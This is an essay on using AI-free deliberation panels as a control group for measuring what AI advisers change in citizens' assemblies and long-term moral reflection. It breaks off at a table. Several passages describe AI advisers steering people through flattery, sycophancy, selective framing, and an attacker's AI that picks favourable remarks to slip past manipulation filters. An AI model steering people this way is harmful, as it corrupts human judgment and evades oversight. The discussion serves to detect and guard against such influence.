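# Unassisted human deliberation as a baseline for AI-assisted reflection

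## AI advice in collective moral reflection and the case for a comparison group

Unassisted human deliberation is discussion and judgment by people without help from AI. It can serve as a baseline when other people consider the same question with AI advice, because anyone can then compare the two sets of conclusions. The proposal to keep some deliberation free of AI for this purpose draws on two older practices, the control groups of experimental science and public forums in which ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, study a question and give a verdict. It also responds to a newer worry that humanity may settle some of its largest moral questions with AI advisers and be unable to tell what the advisers contributed.

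Suppose that an international assembly must recommend whether to let digital minds (persons or agents that run on computers) settle other star systems. The philosopher William MacAskill takes this possibility seriously in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can multiply faster than humans and cross interstellar distances more easily. He adds that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. As things stand, he thinks there is a fair chance that whoever grabs them first will keep them, so the effects of a mistaken recommendation could last indefinitely.

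The members of the assembly are nurses, bus drivers and retired accountants who know little about this. So they consult an AI adviser, meaning a system that informs, questions, mediates or recommends while people form a judgment. The adviser explains the physics, lays out the moral arguments and answers questions at any hour. After several weekends, 70 percent of the members vote to permit settlement.

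The members do not know how much of that 70 percent is due to the adviser. Even a full transcript of the adviser's words would not show what the members would have concluded without it.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious setting for this problem is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before it takes irreversible steps. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have both promoted the idea. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), it is the second of three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low and stable level, then reflects, and then goes on to achieve its potential. The forum post *what is existential security*, which is mostly extracts from the book, sets out this sequence. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from Ord in which humanity uses the middle phase to "take our time to reflect upon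 what we truly desire".

MacAskill's argument for a long reflection starts from the history of moral error. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he points out that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, thought slavery was justified. People today probably hold some equally bad views without suspecting it, and it would be unwise to spread across the galaxy guided by those views. Since civilisation might last billions of years, MacAskill thinks it has time to wait. He imagines ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, and elsewhere suggests a million years.

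Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also excerpts, does not find this reassuring. Gloor objects that a future in the hands of careful, modest altruists is the one that least needs protecting, and worries that events will pass a point of no return before any such people are in charge. This is a fair objection to relying on the long reflection as a safety net. It also draws attention to how a society reflects, because a society could hold a long debate, feel satisfied with it, and still let something other than good argument decide the outcome.

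Supporters of the long reflection have always expected AI to take part. In interviews, MacAskill has said that telling obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then act on it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He would have AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people keep the judgments about right and wrong, or hand them over only gradually. His later Forethought essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal and notes that it might not take long in calendar time, because superintelligent systems could do so much thinking. If so, AI's share of the work would grow, and machines would do most of the thinking in a debate that took years rather than the millennia humans would need alone.

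Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. Even if both are right about the value of good advice, the assembly would still want to know whether the advice it got was good, so people who are very enthusiastic about AI advisers can still support a comparison group. The drawback is that if the adviser is as good as they hope, the people who go without it will reason worse.

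### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Nobody has held a long reflection. The nearest existing institutions are much smaller, and two of them matter most here.

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot that learns about a public question, discusses it and makes recommendations. It usually has about 100 to 150 members, balanced to resemble the population, and meets over several weekends. Members hear from experts, campaigners and people affected by the question, talk in small groups with trained facilitators, and settle their recommendations by consensus or vote. Governments and other bodies have run over 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar forums worldwide, according to *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, a July 2026 paper from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes them. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues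 that such forums are exceptionally well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it. The question about digital settlers is partly about such values and risks.

A deliberative poll measures opinion and need not produce a joint recommendation. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers ask a random, representative sample about a set of policy proposals and give everyone vetted, balanced briefing materials. Participants then meet in small moderated groups and put questions to competing experts, before answering the original questions again. The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the proposals properly. Average opinion often moves substantially, and it did so long before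 people could consult AI chatbots.

Groups already use AI in collective deliberation, to quite different degrees. In Esch-sur-Alzette, a 40-person assembly worked in seven languages, and a tool called Dembrane gave each member a summary of the day in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed it. In Japan, assembly members have used a tool that asks them about their own views between the expert's talk and the group discussion. DemocracyNext reports and approves of both uses, with reservations. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* describes a trial of ChatGPT as a source of briefing material on assisted dying. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) considers the use of a chatbot within an assembly. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements a divided group might accept, did better than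 human mediators at finding common ground, according to the summary in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026).

A translation tool mostly leaves the argument unchanged. A briefing tool determines which facts people have when they start to argue, and a mediation tool supplies the words in which a group recognises its own agreement. The more a tool shapes the deliberation, the harder it becomes for members to separate their own contribution from the machine's.

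### Steering, and why it can go unnoticed

An adviser steers people when it pushes them toward a conclusion by means other than reasons they would endorse on reflection. This definition allows ordinary persuasion, so an adviser that changes a member's mind by truthfully pointing out that a settlement could never be recalled once launched has helped. It would be steering if it changed the member's mind through flattery, false urgency or a habit of leaving out the best objection. Steering can be unintentional, because training could give an adviser a bias that its developers never wanted and do not know about.

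The line is hard to draw in practice. Paul Christiano's *decoupling deliberation from competition* proposes shielding deliberation from the pressures of rivalry. In the discussion under it, one commenter observes that people could agree not to manipulate each other, but someone would first have to define manipulation, and complains that almost nobody is working on this. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut, McCroskery and colleagues (2024) map mechanisms by which AI systems persuade, but describe the map as only a starting point.

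There are several reasons to expect that people who have been steered won't notice it. The simplest is that successful steering leaves them with reasons for their view. A member who never heard the best objection can still explain sincerely and clearly why settlement should go ahead, and nothing in the explanation will show that the objection is missing. DemocracyNext quotes Shutaro Aoyama, a developer of the Japanese reflection tool, describing a similar failure in his own kind of product, which he calls "ventriloquism with good UX". Question order and summary language shape what people think, and in the worst case the system composes a coherent view and presents it to the user as their own.

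An AI can also influence people without giving them an argument to inspect. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which people made a choice after an AI had supposedly predicted it. The prediction was already fixed, so they were free to take the option that paid more. Yet believing in the prediction made people more likely to treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI had foreseen, even though the AI had made no prediction. A human expert's prediction had an even stronger effect, so this susceptibility isn't specific to AI, but an assembly that regards its adviser as very wise will be highly susceptible.

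A person's impression of an adviser also reveals little about its effect. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models. Participants rated some models as clearly more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, but the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the models changed people's views. This result may also limit what can be learned by checking one AI adviser against another. If the leading models all move people in much the same way, their agreement is weak evidence that none of them is steering. MacAskill makes the related point in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies, and a few people within each, currently decide what character these systems have.

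Questioning an AI adviser directly may make things worse. Walsh reports on a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check GPT-4's answers during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model's replies defended those answers. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may behave better, but Walsh's advice to check answers outside the conversation in question is sound for any of them.

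### What a control group does

Suppose that only 45 percent of the assembly's members favoured settlement when they arrived, compared with 70 percent afterwards. The adviser may not have caused all of that 25-point rise, because members also heard experts, read briefings and argued with each other, and deliberative polls show that these activities shift opinion without AI advice. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the adviser's effect from theirs.

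A control group separates the AI adviser's effect from that of the rest of the deliberation, because it goes through everything the first group does except the one thing under study. Here, an assisted panel deliberates with the AI adviser, while an unassisted panel has the same question, experts and number of weekends but may not use AI advisers. If 70 percent of the assisted panel and 50 percent of the unassisted panel end up in favour, the adviser's contribution is about 20 points, give or take chance variation.

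That reading holds only if the panels were alike to begin with, which experimenters arrange through random assignment. If members chose their own panel, people who like technology would tend to choose the one with the adviser, and they might favour digital settlers even without its advice. Assigning each member by coin toss makes the choice of panel independent of religion, schooling and feelings about computers. Some differences between the panels will remain by chance, but they tend to shrink as the panels grow, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone would plausibly produce.

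The 20-point gap measures the adviser's total effect, whether it came from helping or steering. The unassisted panel may have misunderstood the physics, and the adviser may have saved the other panel from the same mistake. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but they still have to find out what caused it.

Researchers already use comparison groups. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polls, two of which had a control group of people randomly assigned not to deliberate. For the third, the analysis could not separate the effect of deliberation on the spread of opinion from changes that would have happened anyway. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares three activities before an anonymous group discussion: only watching a short video, following written instructions for reflecting on one's views, and reflecting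 in dialogue with an AI. The written-instructions group lets researchers distinguish the benefits of using AI from the benefits of stopping to think.

*DeliberationBench* comes closest to using human deliberation as a standard for measuring AI influence. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals that Americans had debated in four deliberative polls between 2019 and 2023, and randomly assigned their own participants to discuss either a set of those proposals or, as a control, travel with a chatbot. The proposals that gained support in the human polls generally also gained support after the chatbot conversations. This pattern did not appear in the travel group, so it came from discussing the proposals rather than merely from using a chatbot. However, opinions drew closer together in the human polls but spread slightly further apart after the chatbot conversations. The gap between Democrats and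 Republicans also narrowed after the polls but not after the chats.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, though their analysis does not confirm it. The difference may instead arise because the poll participants spent their time with people who disagreed with them, whereas the chatbot users spent about ten minutes alone with a chatbot. The two groups also answered years apart, and participants were not randomly assigned to them. Old polls are a cheap and useful baseline, but AI is only one of several possible causes of any difference from them. Comparing against an unassisted panel that meets at the same time and on the same terms removes most of the other causes.

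### Three jobs for unassisted deliberation

Measuring what AI advice changes is the task with the best record so far, and it needs no formal authority. Researchers can do it on practice questions, publish the results and leave the response to the developers of AI advisers.

Unassisted deliberation could also check a particular decision before it takes effect. In the example, the recommendation to permit settlement would wait until a panel without AI had considered the question, and a large difference between the panels would trigger delay or further inquiry. Parts of this idea have already been proposed. MacAskill wants people to keep the final moral judgments, and he recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless someone reauthorises them after a set period. Reauthorisation gives people time to reconsider but does not by itself supply an independent view, since those who reauthorise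 may consult the same adviser. No government or assembly appears to run a standing panel that works without AI and serves as a formal check on conclusions reached with it. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, judges that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation in ways that serve democracy, which may partly explain why no such panel seems to exist.

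The remaining task is to keep people practising deliberation. DemocracyNext compares deliberative skills, such as listening, giving reasons and tolerating conflict, to muscles that weaken without exercise, and asks whether people are more or less capable once a tool is gone. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let AI form their opinions may lose some of their ability to reason independently. Both accept AI in assemblies but favour tools that make people do more of the thinking, and the second recommends making AI assistance optional rather than the default. A society that can deliberate only with AI is also in trouble if prices rise, a supplier withdraws or the AI adviser turns out to be untrustworthy.

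A single panel will not do all three jobs equally well. An experimenter can learn a lot from two hundred people deliberating on a question of no consequence. A panel meant to check AI advice has to address the real question early enough to affect the decision, and someone has to be obliged to consider its answer. A panel of a hundred keeps only those hundred people in practice at deliberating without AI, so a country that wanted to maintain that ability in more people would have to hold unassisted deliberations widely and often, including on questions where nobody distrusts the AI's advice.

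## How an unassisted process can reveal steering

An unassisted panel can reveal steering only if steered people reach different conclusions than they would have reached on their own. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), expressed a version of this idea mathematically in 2012 for a different purpose. He wanted to give a very powerful AI a safe goal without first writing down everything humans value.

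### One person thinking alone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The designer picks a process for working out what is good and tells the AI to aim at whatever that process would conclude, rather than listing what is good. *Indirect decision theory* puts this into one definition: the value of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

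In Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the process is the reflection of a single simulated person. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, this person has enormous computing power, can make copies of himself, and at the end reports what he values. He is defined mathematically as the simplest system that would match detailed recordings of a real human. The AI only has to make good guesses about how the simulation would come out; it does not have to run it.

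Early commenters stressed that the simulated person should receive no messages from the AI. An AI that could write to him might persuade him to want something easy to supply, and would then meet its own standard perfectly. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways in which an AI that learns values by asking people questions could bend their answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions, or use words that it and they understood differently. In Armstrong's most interesting example, the trolley problem, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the cases are formally quite similar. An AI could get a particular answer by describing whichever case produced it, without saying anything false.

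Christiano claimed only that his definition was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, not that it solved the problem of controlling AI. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* (2012) dismisses the scheme as a way of handing the hard work to imaginary people. A defender of the scheme replies in the discussion that the AI needs only a probable answer, and that people make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow without simulating themselves. That is true, but people can check those guesses the next day, while nobody could check the AI's guesses about centuries of imaginary reflection.

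Christiano later replaced the imaginary person with real people. He worried that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that simulated people in such strange circumstances might reach conclusions that real people would not. In the later version, people deliberate in the real world while their AI protects them, and the standard is what they actually conclude. They are no longer isolated, so an AI that aims at whatever they conclude has a reason to tamper with their thinking.

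Christiano's patch is to ask people at short intervals, say every hour, what fraction of their value was lost through the changes in them since the last check. The AI's score is the product of the fractions that remain. An hour of brainwashing would bring the score close to zero. Slow steering is harder to catch, because few people could notice a loss of a hundredth of one percent in an hour, yet losing that much every hour would leave about 42 percent after a year. Christiano accepts that the checker must understand the situation as well as the AI does.

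### Shielding deliberation from competition

Christiano set out the wider aim in his 2021 essay on decoupling deliberation from competition. In it, two rivals, Alice and Bob, would each like time to work out what they want. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt much of economic development as well as war, because either could give one of them a lasting advantage. Christiano suggests that they instead keep competing through AI systems, which make money, fight and keep them safe while they think. Later, Alice and Bob tell the AI systems how to use the influence the systems have gained. If this works, Alice's conclusions about right and wrong will not depend much on who is winning.

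Christiano admits that persuasion is the weak point. Alice can't deliberate well without talking to other people, but every conversation gives someone an opening to manipulate her. If her AI kept out all persuasion, it would keep out the good arguments too. Christiano doubts that anyone can completely separate good arguments from manipulation.

The shield would also remove competition, which Christiano thinks currently acts as a check on deliberation, and he finds the prospect of losing it scary. Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for years on the forum LessWrong, suggested in the comments that human reasoning may have got as far as it did only because rivals forced each other to reason well, and that it might drift without that pressure. Dai expects bad deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10 percent would be lost to mistakes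 the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 percent to harder ones. Neither based these figures on a calculation. But if Dai is even partly right, protecting people from outside influence will not by itself make them reason well, and that includes a panel protected from AI advisers.

### The argument from X, X′ and X″

Christiano and Dai argued about manipulation at greater length in the comments under Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a story about a society that loses control of its AI systems. Dai asked what would stop nations, political factions and individuals from bombarding each other with AI-written propaganda until everyone went mad. Part of Christiano's answer was that automated systems would screen most messages first and tell the recipient what effect each one was meant to have.

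Dai replied with a difficult case for Christiano's filters. Suppose Dai tells an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for a very long time if necessary, and convert him to some moral theory without triggering the filters. How would the filters distinguish this from a normal conversation about ethics?

Christiano thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If the attacker's AI picks a message because it will probably lead him into error, an equally good AI on his side can see the same probability. He makes the argument with three quantities:

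- X is the judgment he would reach after an idealised process of deliberation.
- X′ is the judgment that a real process of deliberation produces.
- X″ is his AI's best estimate of X once it has seen X′, and the AI acts on this estimate.

The attacker tries to move X″ by sending a message that distorts X′. Christiano concludes that if his AI knows what the attacker knows, the message can't push X″ in any direction the attacker could predict. He also concludes that if the message shifts X′ in a predictable direction, his AI knows that X′ has become less informative about X.

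For example, suppose 100 assemblies each consider a yes-or-no question like the one about digital settlers. The ideal answer is yes for 50 of them and no for the other 50, and real deliberation reaches the ideal answer 80 percent of the time. So 50 assemblies say yes, and 40 of those are right. Now an attacker sends a message that turns half of the no verdicts into yes verdicts, regardless of the merits. There are then 75 yes verdicts, of which 45 are right. The message has reduced the share of yes verdicts that are right from 80 percent to 60 percent.

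An AI that knows about the message will trust a yes less. The attacker wins 25 extra verdicts, but the AI's estimate of the chance that yes is the ideal answer, averaged over all 100 assemblies, stays at 50 percent, the same as without the message.

The message destroys information because it makes people say yes whether or not yes is right. *Superintelligence 21* makes the same point about an AI whose owner calls some of its actions "friendly". If the AI treats the word as a clue to what the owner values, it gains nothing by tricking the owner into using the word more often, because the trick makes the word "a less good clue". If a message raised every judgment by exactly two points and the AI knew this, it could subtract the two points and lose no information. But real messages move different people by different amounts that nobody knows exactly.

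This depends on how much the defending AI knows. If it doesn't notice the message, it will keep treating every yes as 80 percent reliable, and its average estimate will rise from 50 to 65 percent. Christiano lists other complications: nobody has defined the ideal process, an AI that defers to people does more than treat their judgments as evidence, and the attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not.

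### Dai's objections

Dai asked how an AI would compute the extent to which a message leads someone away from ideal deliberation. Christiano had no definition. He also thought that ideal deliberation was probably something people do together, which makes the line between it and manipulation even less clear. A good filter might catch threats and plain falsehoods, but Dai was thinking of an ordinary-looking conversation about philosophy that is optimised to produce one conclusion and perhaps contains a philosophical error that neither the listener nor the listener's AI can detect.

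Dai tried to imagine a workable filter. It might model what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people change their minds by thinking and by talking to each other, sometimes in surprising directions, so the model would have to predict those changes too. If Dai came to a new moral view, his own AI might then warn him that voicing it would make Christiano's AI suspicious and could get him blocked.

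Many people would keep quiet after such a warning. Moral progress would then depend more on which opinions the filters classed as normal and let through than on what people thought. A filter built on the typical opinions of Aristotle's Athens would have flagged anyone who condemned slavery. Mistakes in the filters would also be hard to correct, because a person who proposed a correction might look like an attacker.

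Christiano said he had a different kind of filter in mind. He would rather examine how a message affects its reader than guess whether the sender is compromised. But he conceded that in Dai's case, where people reason together about hard moral questions, his proposal would look a lot like the one Dai feared.

He then sketched how the attack might work. The attacker's AI generates several remarks that a human might plausibly make next, and always sends the one that most favours its conclusion. Each remark is natural by itself. Suppose that ordinary remarks typically move a listener about a tenth of a point up or down a 0 to 10 scale, and that these shifts average out to zero. If the AI always sends the most favourable of five, twenty remarks will move the listener up by more than two points on average. Twenty remarks chosen without regard to the conclusion would usually leave the listener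 within about half a point of where they started.

The defender may eventually notice that the remarks all support the same conclusion, but good arguments for a correct conclusion would do that too. To tell the difference, the defender would want to see the remarks that the attacker's AI considered but did not send, and Christiano points out that only the attacker can see those.

### A real panel in place of the ideal

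An unassisted panel provides a rough substitute for the missing remarks, because its members talk without an AI choosing what they hear. If assisted panels regularly finish two points above unassisted ones, the adviser is moving people upward, by good means or bad. Investigators can establish this much without defining ideal deliberation or measuring how far anyone is from it.

The panel also avoids Dai's other difficulties. People who would have changed their minds anyway do so in both panels, so on average these changes cancel out in the comparison. Nobody has to predict what an uncompromised person would think, or block messages that don't match the prediction. The assisted panel hears everything the adviser has to offer, and members of either panel can reach a view that no one has held before.

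The price is that the standard is no longer ideal. X was the judgment of someone with practically unlimited time, whereas the unassisted panel has a few weekends. Its members get tired, misread briefings and defer to whoever speaks with most confidence. In Christiano's terms their verdict is only another X′, so an assisted panel that departs from it may be moving closer to X. (Some philosophers doubt that there is a single X for anyone to move closer to.)

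Comparing panels also reveals a problem later and less precisely than a filter would. A working filter would stop a manipulative message before anyone read it, but investigators can compare the panels only after the assisted panel has finished. They see only a difference between the groups, which does not tell members which remark to distrust. They will miss any influence that reaches both panels, such as a slanted briefing or a persuasive expert who speaks to each.

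### Help, steering and side effects

The difference between the panels, once chance is set aside, is the effect of assistance. It has three parts:

effect of assistance = help + steering + side effects

Help is the movement an adviser causes by giving members reasons they would endorse on reflection. Steering is the movement it causes by persuading them in other ways. Side effects are changes caused by the adviser's presence rather than its arguments. For example, members who spend an hour typing questions have one less hour to argue with each other. Time spent alone with a chatbot may have had a similar side effect in *DeliberationBench*.

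Each part can be positive or negative, depending on which way it moves opinion. On a scale where 0 means the assembly should never permit digital minds to settle other star systems and 10 means it should permit them to start now, help is negative whenever good reasons lower support.

Suppose that the unassisted panel averages 5, the assisted panel averages 7, and there are no side effects. The adviser corrected a common mistake about the physics, which raised support by 1.5 points, and flattered people who spoke up for settlement, which raised it by another 0.5. Three quarters of the difference is an improvement, but investigators see only the 2-point total. They would see the same total if the adviser had given no help and steered people by 2 points, or if it had helped by 3 and steered by −1. They need further tests to separate help from steering.

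Even such tests may not fully separate help from steering. An adviser that has earned members' trust by being right about physics can more easily steer them on ethics, and part of the change in their views then results from the help and the steering together.

Now suppose that the adviser truthfully explains that nobody could recall the settlers once they had left, which lowers support by 0.5. The same flattery as before raises it by 0.5, so the difference between the panels is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Both panels average 5, and the AI advice appears to have made no difference, even though the adviser steered its panel as far as in the first case. Without the flattery, the members would have finished at 4.5.

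Investigators who compare only averages can also miss steering. An adviser that tells all its users what they want to hear might raise enthusiasts' support by a point and lower sceptics' support by a point. If the panel has equal numbers of each, its average stays the same while its members move further apart.

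## What "unassisted" can coherently mean

A natural objection is that no human judgment is free of outside help. Without her AI adviser, a retired accountant on the assembly still thinks in a language she did not invent and uses arithmetic she learned at school. Someone else wrote her briefing, an expert explained it to her, and a facilitator decides when she speaks. Her views about duties to strangers may come from a church or a trade union. If all of this can stay, removing only the AI seems arbitrary, because a panel without newspapers, or without statistics, would be just as "unassisted". There is then no special reason to call the judgment that remains the human one.

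### The extended mind

This objection has a philosophical basis in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that thinking can take place partly outside the head. In the computer game Tetris, one of their examples, players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine turning a shape, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call its work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers count the button's work as part of the thinking too, because it does the same job.

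Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. Taking away his notebook would then be like damaging her memory. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues more cautiously that even if an AI system only supports a person's reasoning, anyone who disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to what they cut off.

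On this view, people on an unassisted panel are thinking with part of their minds missing, so their deliberation would be a strange standard for judging how people think with their minds intact.

An assembly's AI adviser probably isn't part of anyone's mind in this sense. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook, can get at it easily, trusts it automatically, and consciously accepted its contents when he wrote them down. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a person who uses a language model well does not meet these conditions, because she does not accept its answers automatically. She consults it as she might consult a doctor. But some members probably ask a chatbot about everything and believe what it tells them, and they are much closer to Otto. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats the spread of thinking beyond the head as a matter of degree. If that is right, the objection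 will get stronger as people rely more on AI.

Even an adviser that was part of a member's mind could mislead her. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he believes the wrong address and walks to the wrong place. They also ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. A company that retrains a popular AI adviser could likewise change what millions of people rely on, all at once. So people who accept the extended mind thesis have more reason than others to find out what the adviser contributes.

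### Reasoning as argument

Psychology gives a second reason to doubt unaided judgment. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade each other and evaluate each other's arguments. If so, a person who reasons alone will mostly collect support for what she already believes, because nobody is there to object.

Their most striking evidence comes from a card puzzle called the Wason selection task. The experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asks which ones a person must turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is the cards showing a vowel and an odd number, and most people overlook the odd number. About 10 percent of people solve the puzzle alone, but the figure reached 80 percent in experiments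 where people worked in groups. Transcripts show that most people change their answer only after someone has thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong, so they are not just copying the cleverest member of the group.

This is a good reason not to use a solitary thinker, such as Christiano's simulated person, as the model of unaided judgment. It is less of a problem for an unassisted panel, whose members can argue with each other, provided they disagree. Mercier and Sperber report that when people who already share a view discuss it, they tend to become more convinced of it, since each hears new reasons for it and no objections. A panel of twelve people who all favor digital settlement would therefore be a poor baseline, even if none of them had ever used a computer.

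The card puzzle also has an answer that anyone who finds it can demonstrate to the others. The question about digital settlers has no such answer, so the jump from 10 to 80 percent is weak evidence that a panel arguing about it would get it right.

### The problem of ideal conditions

If ordinary judgment always has help, perhaps investigators should measure both panels against what people would conclude under ideal conditions. Many philosophers think that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value, but it is difficult to decide what counts as ideal.

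In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith discusses how procedures for ideal reflection that all look reasonable can lead the same person to opposite values. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. If her ideal reflection includes reading it, she will become an egoist who thinks the book opened her eyes; otherwise she will remain an altruist who thinks it brainwashes people.

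Carlsmith considers three ways to choose between such procedures and finds problems with each:

- The ideal procedure might be the one that gives her full information. But people who learn the same facts in a different order may end up with different values, and no fact determines how much weight she should give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition.
- It might be the procedure she prefers now. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to value, and this answer leaves no room for her to be mistaken about how to reflect.
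- It might be the procedure she would prefer after ideal reflection. This is circular, and a brainwashed person may be delighted with the procedure that brainwashed her.

David Enoch asks in *Why idealize?* (2005) why anyone should care about idealised judgments at all. When people want to know the time, they trust someone with a good watch and good light because that person's judgment tracks it. But if a person's values depend on her own responses, her better-informed responses have no independent fact to track, so we need a different reason to prefer them. David Sobel replied that such a reason exists, and Enoch rejected the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. People who believe in independent moral facts avoid Enoch's question, but they have no agreed list of those facts to test a procedure against.

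Information clearly helps with some mistakes. A person about to drink petrol that she thinks is gin would want to know, and so would an assembly that has misunderstood the physics. Carlsmith also allows that many procedures might converge, or at least agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of a person would decide to devote her life to eating bricks, for example. But this agreement may not extend to the question before the assembly. The assisted panel has heard more objections, while the unassisted panel has spent more time listening to other people, and calling either of these the more ideal way to reflect is already a value judgment.

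### One specified difference

These arguments make it hard to believe in pure human judgment, but a comparison does not require it. A control group only has to lack the one thing under study, in this case AI assistance, so both panels can keep their language, schooling, experts and facilitators. A study of newspapers could likewise use a control panel that went without them.

Even the case for the extended mind relies on this kind of comparison. The Tetris timings show what the button contributes by comparing how long it takes to turn a shape with it and without it. This doesn't require assuming that the mind of a player without the button is free of outside influence.

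The word "unassisted" needs a specification. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report the people studied, the task, one group's access to AI, what the other group had instead, the size of the effect, and the time period. It also criticizes many published thresholds for AI capabilities for referring to human performance without specifying whether the humans may use AI.

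Two recent benchmarks show how much this can matter. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) compares an AI agent with a "human baseline", but it let the human participants use a coding assistant that ran Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. The result shows how the agent compares with people using the same model, but reveals little about what people can do without AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, is more careful. It gave its human experts the same AI coder that the competing AI systems had, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, so they had no AI help with the skill being tested.

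### Hard cases

Many ordinary search engines now put an AI-written summary on the results page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health topics, with a summary that stressed benefits, a summary that stressed harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted people's attitudes in the direction of the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone from the median to the 60th percentile. An "unassisted" panel that used such a search engine would therefore still receive some AI advice.

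Researchers can turn off AI summaries. In an eight-week trial with beginners in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used firewalls to block AI summaries and chatbots for the control group. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, since a stranger might have answered their questions. The other group also had the internet, plus language models and training in how to use them. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also disabled AI features in its control group's search engine, but gave the ChatGPT group no search engine. A gap between its groups could therefore come from having ChatGPT or from not having a search engine. An assembly can avoid this problem by giving both panels the same filtered search engine and giving only one of them the adviser.

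An expert witness who prepared with AI is harder to deal with. If she speaks to both panels, the comparison still measures what members gain from having their own adviser, but her testimony may repeat some of the adviser's arguments. Suppose the adviser would raise average support for settlement from 5 to 7 on the ten-point scale, and arguments responsible for 0.5 of this rise also appear in her testimony. If hearing them twice has no further effect, the assisted panel still finishes at 7 but the unassisted panel finishes at 5.5, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. Organisers could look for a witness who prepared without AI. If they cannot find one, they should say so and describe the result as the effect of members' own access to an adviser rather than of AI as a whole.

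If the briefing is translated, the organisers can copy *TasteVal* and give both panels the same machine translation. The panels then still differ only in whether they have the adviser, but a slant in the translation will not show up in the gap between them because it affects both. For example, the software might translate "digital mind" with a word that usually means "program", which might make both panels care less about the settlers. Giving the unassisted panel a human translation would not help much, because the gap would then mix the effect of the translation with the effect of the adviser. Organisers worried about the translation could test it separately, with two panels that differ only in which version they read.

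### Three baselines

In all of these cases, the unassisted panel consists of people who live in a world full of AI and go without it for a few weekends. People sometimes have a different baseline in mind, and some disagreements about whether unassisted judgment is possible come from confusing the two baselines.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI now | What does this adviser change in a deliberation today? | Yes, with an unassisted panel |
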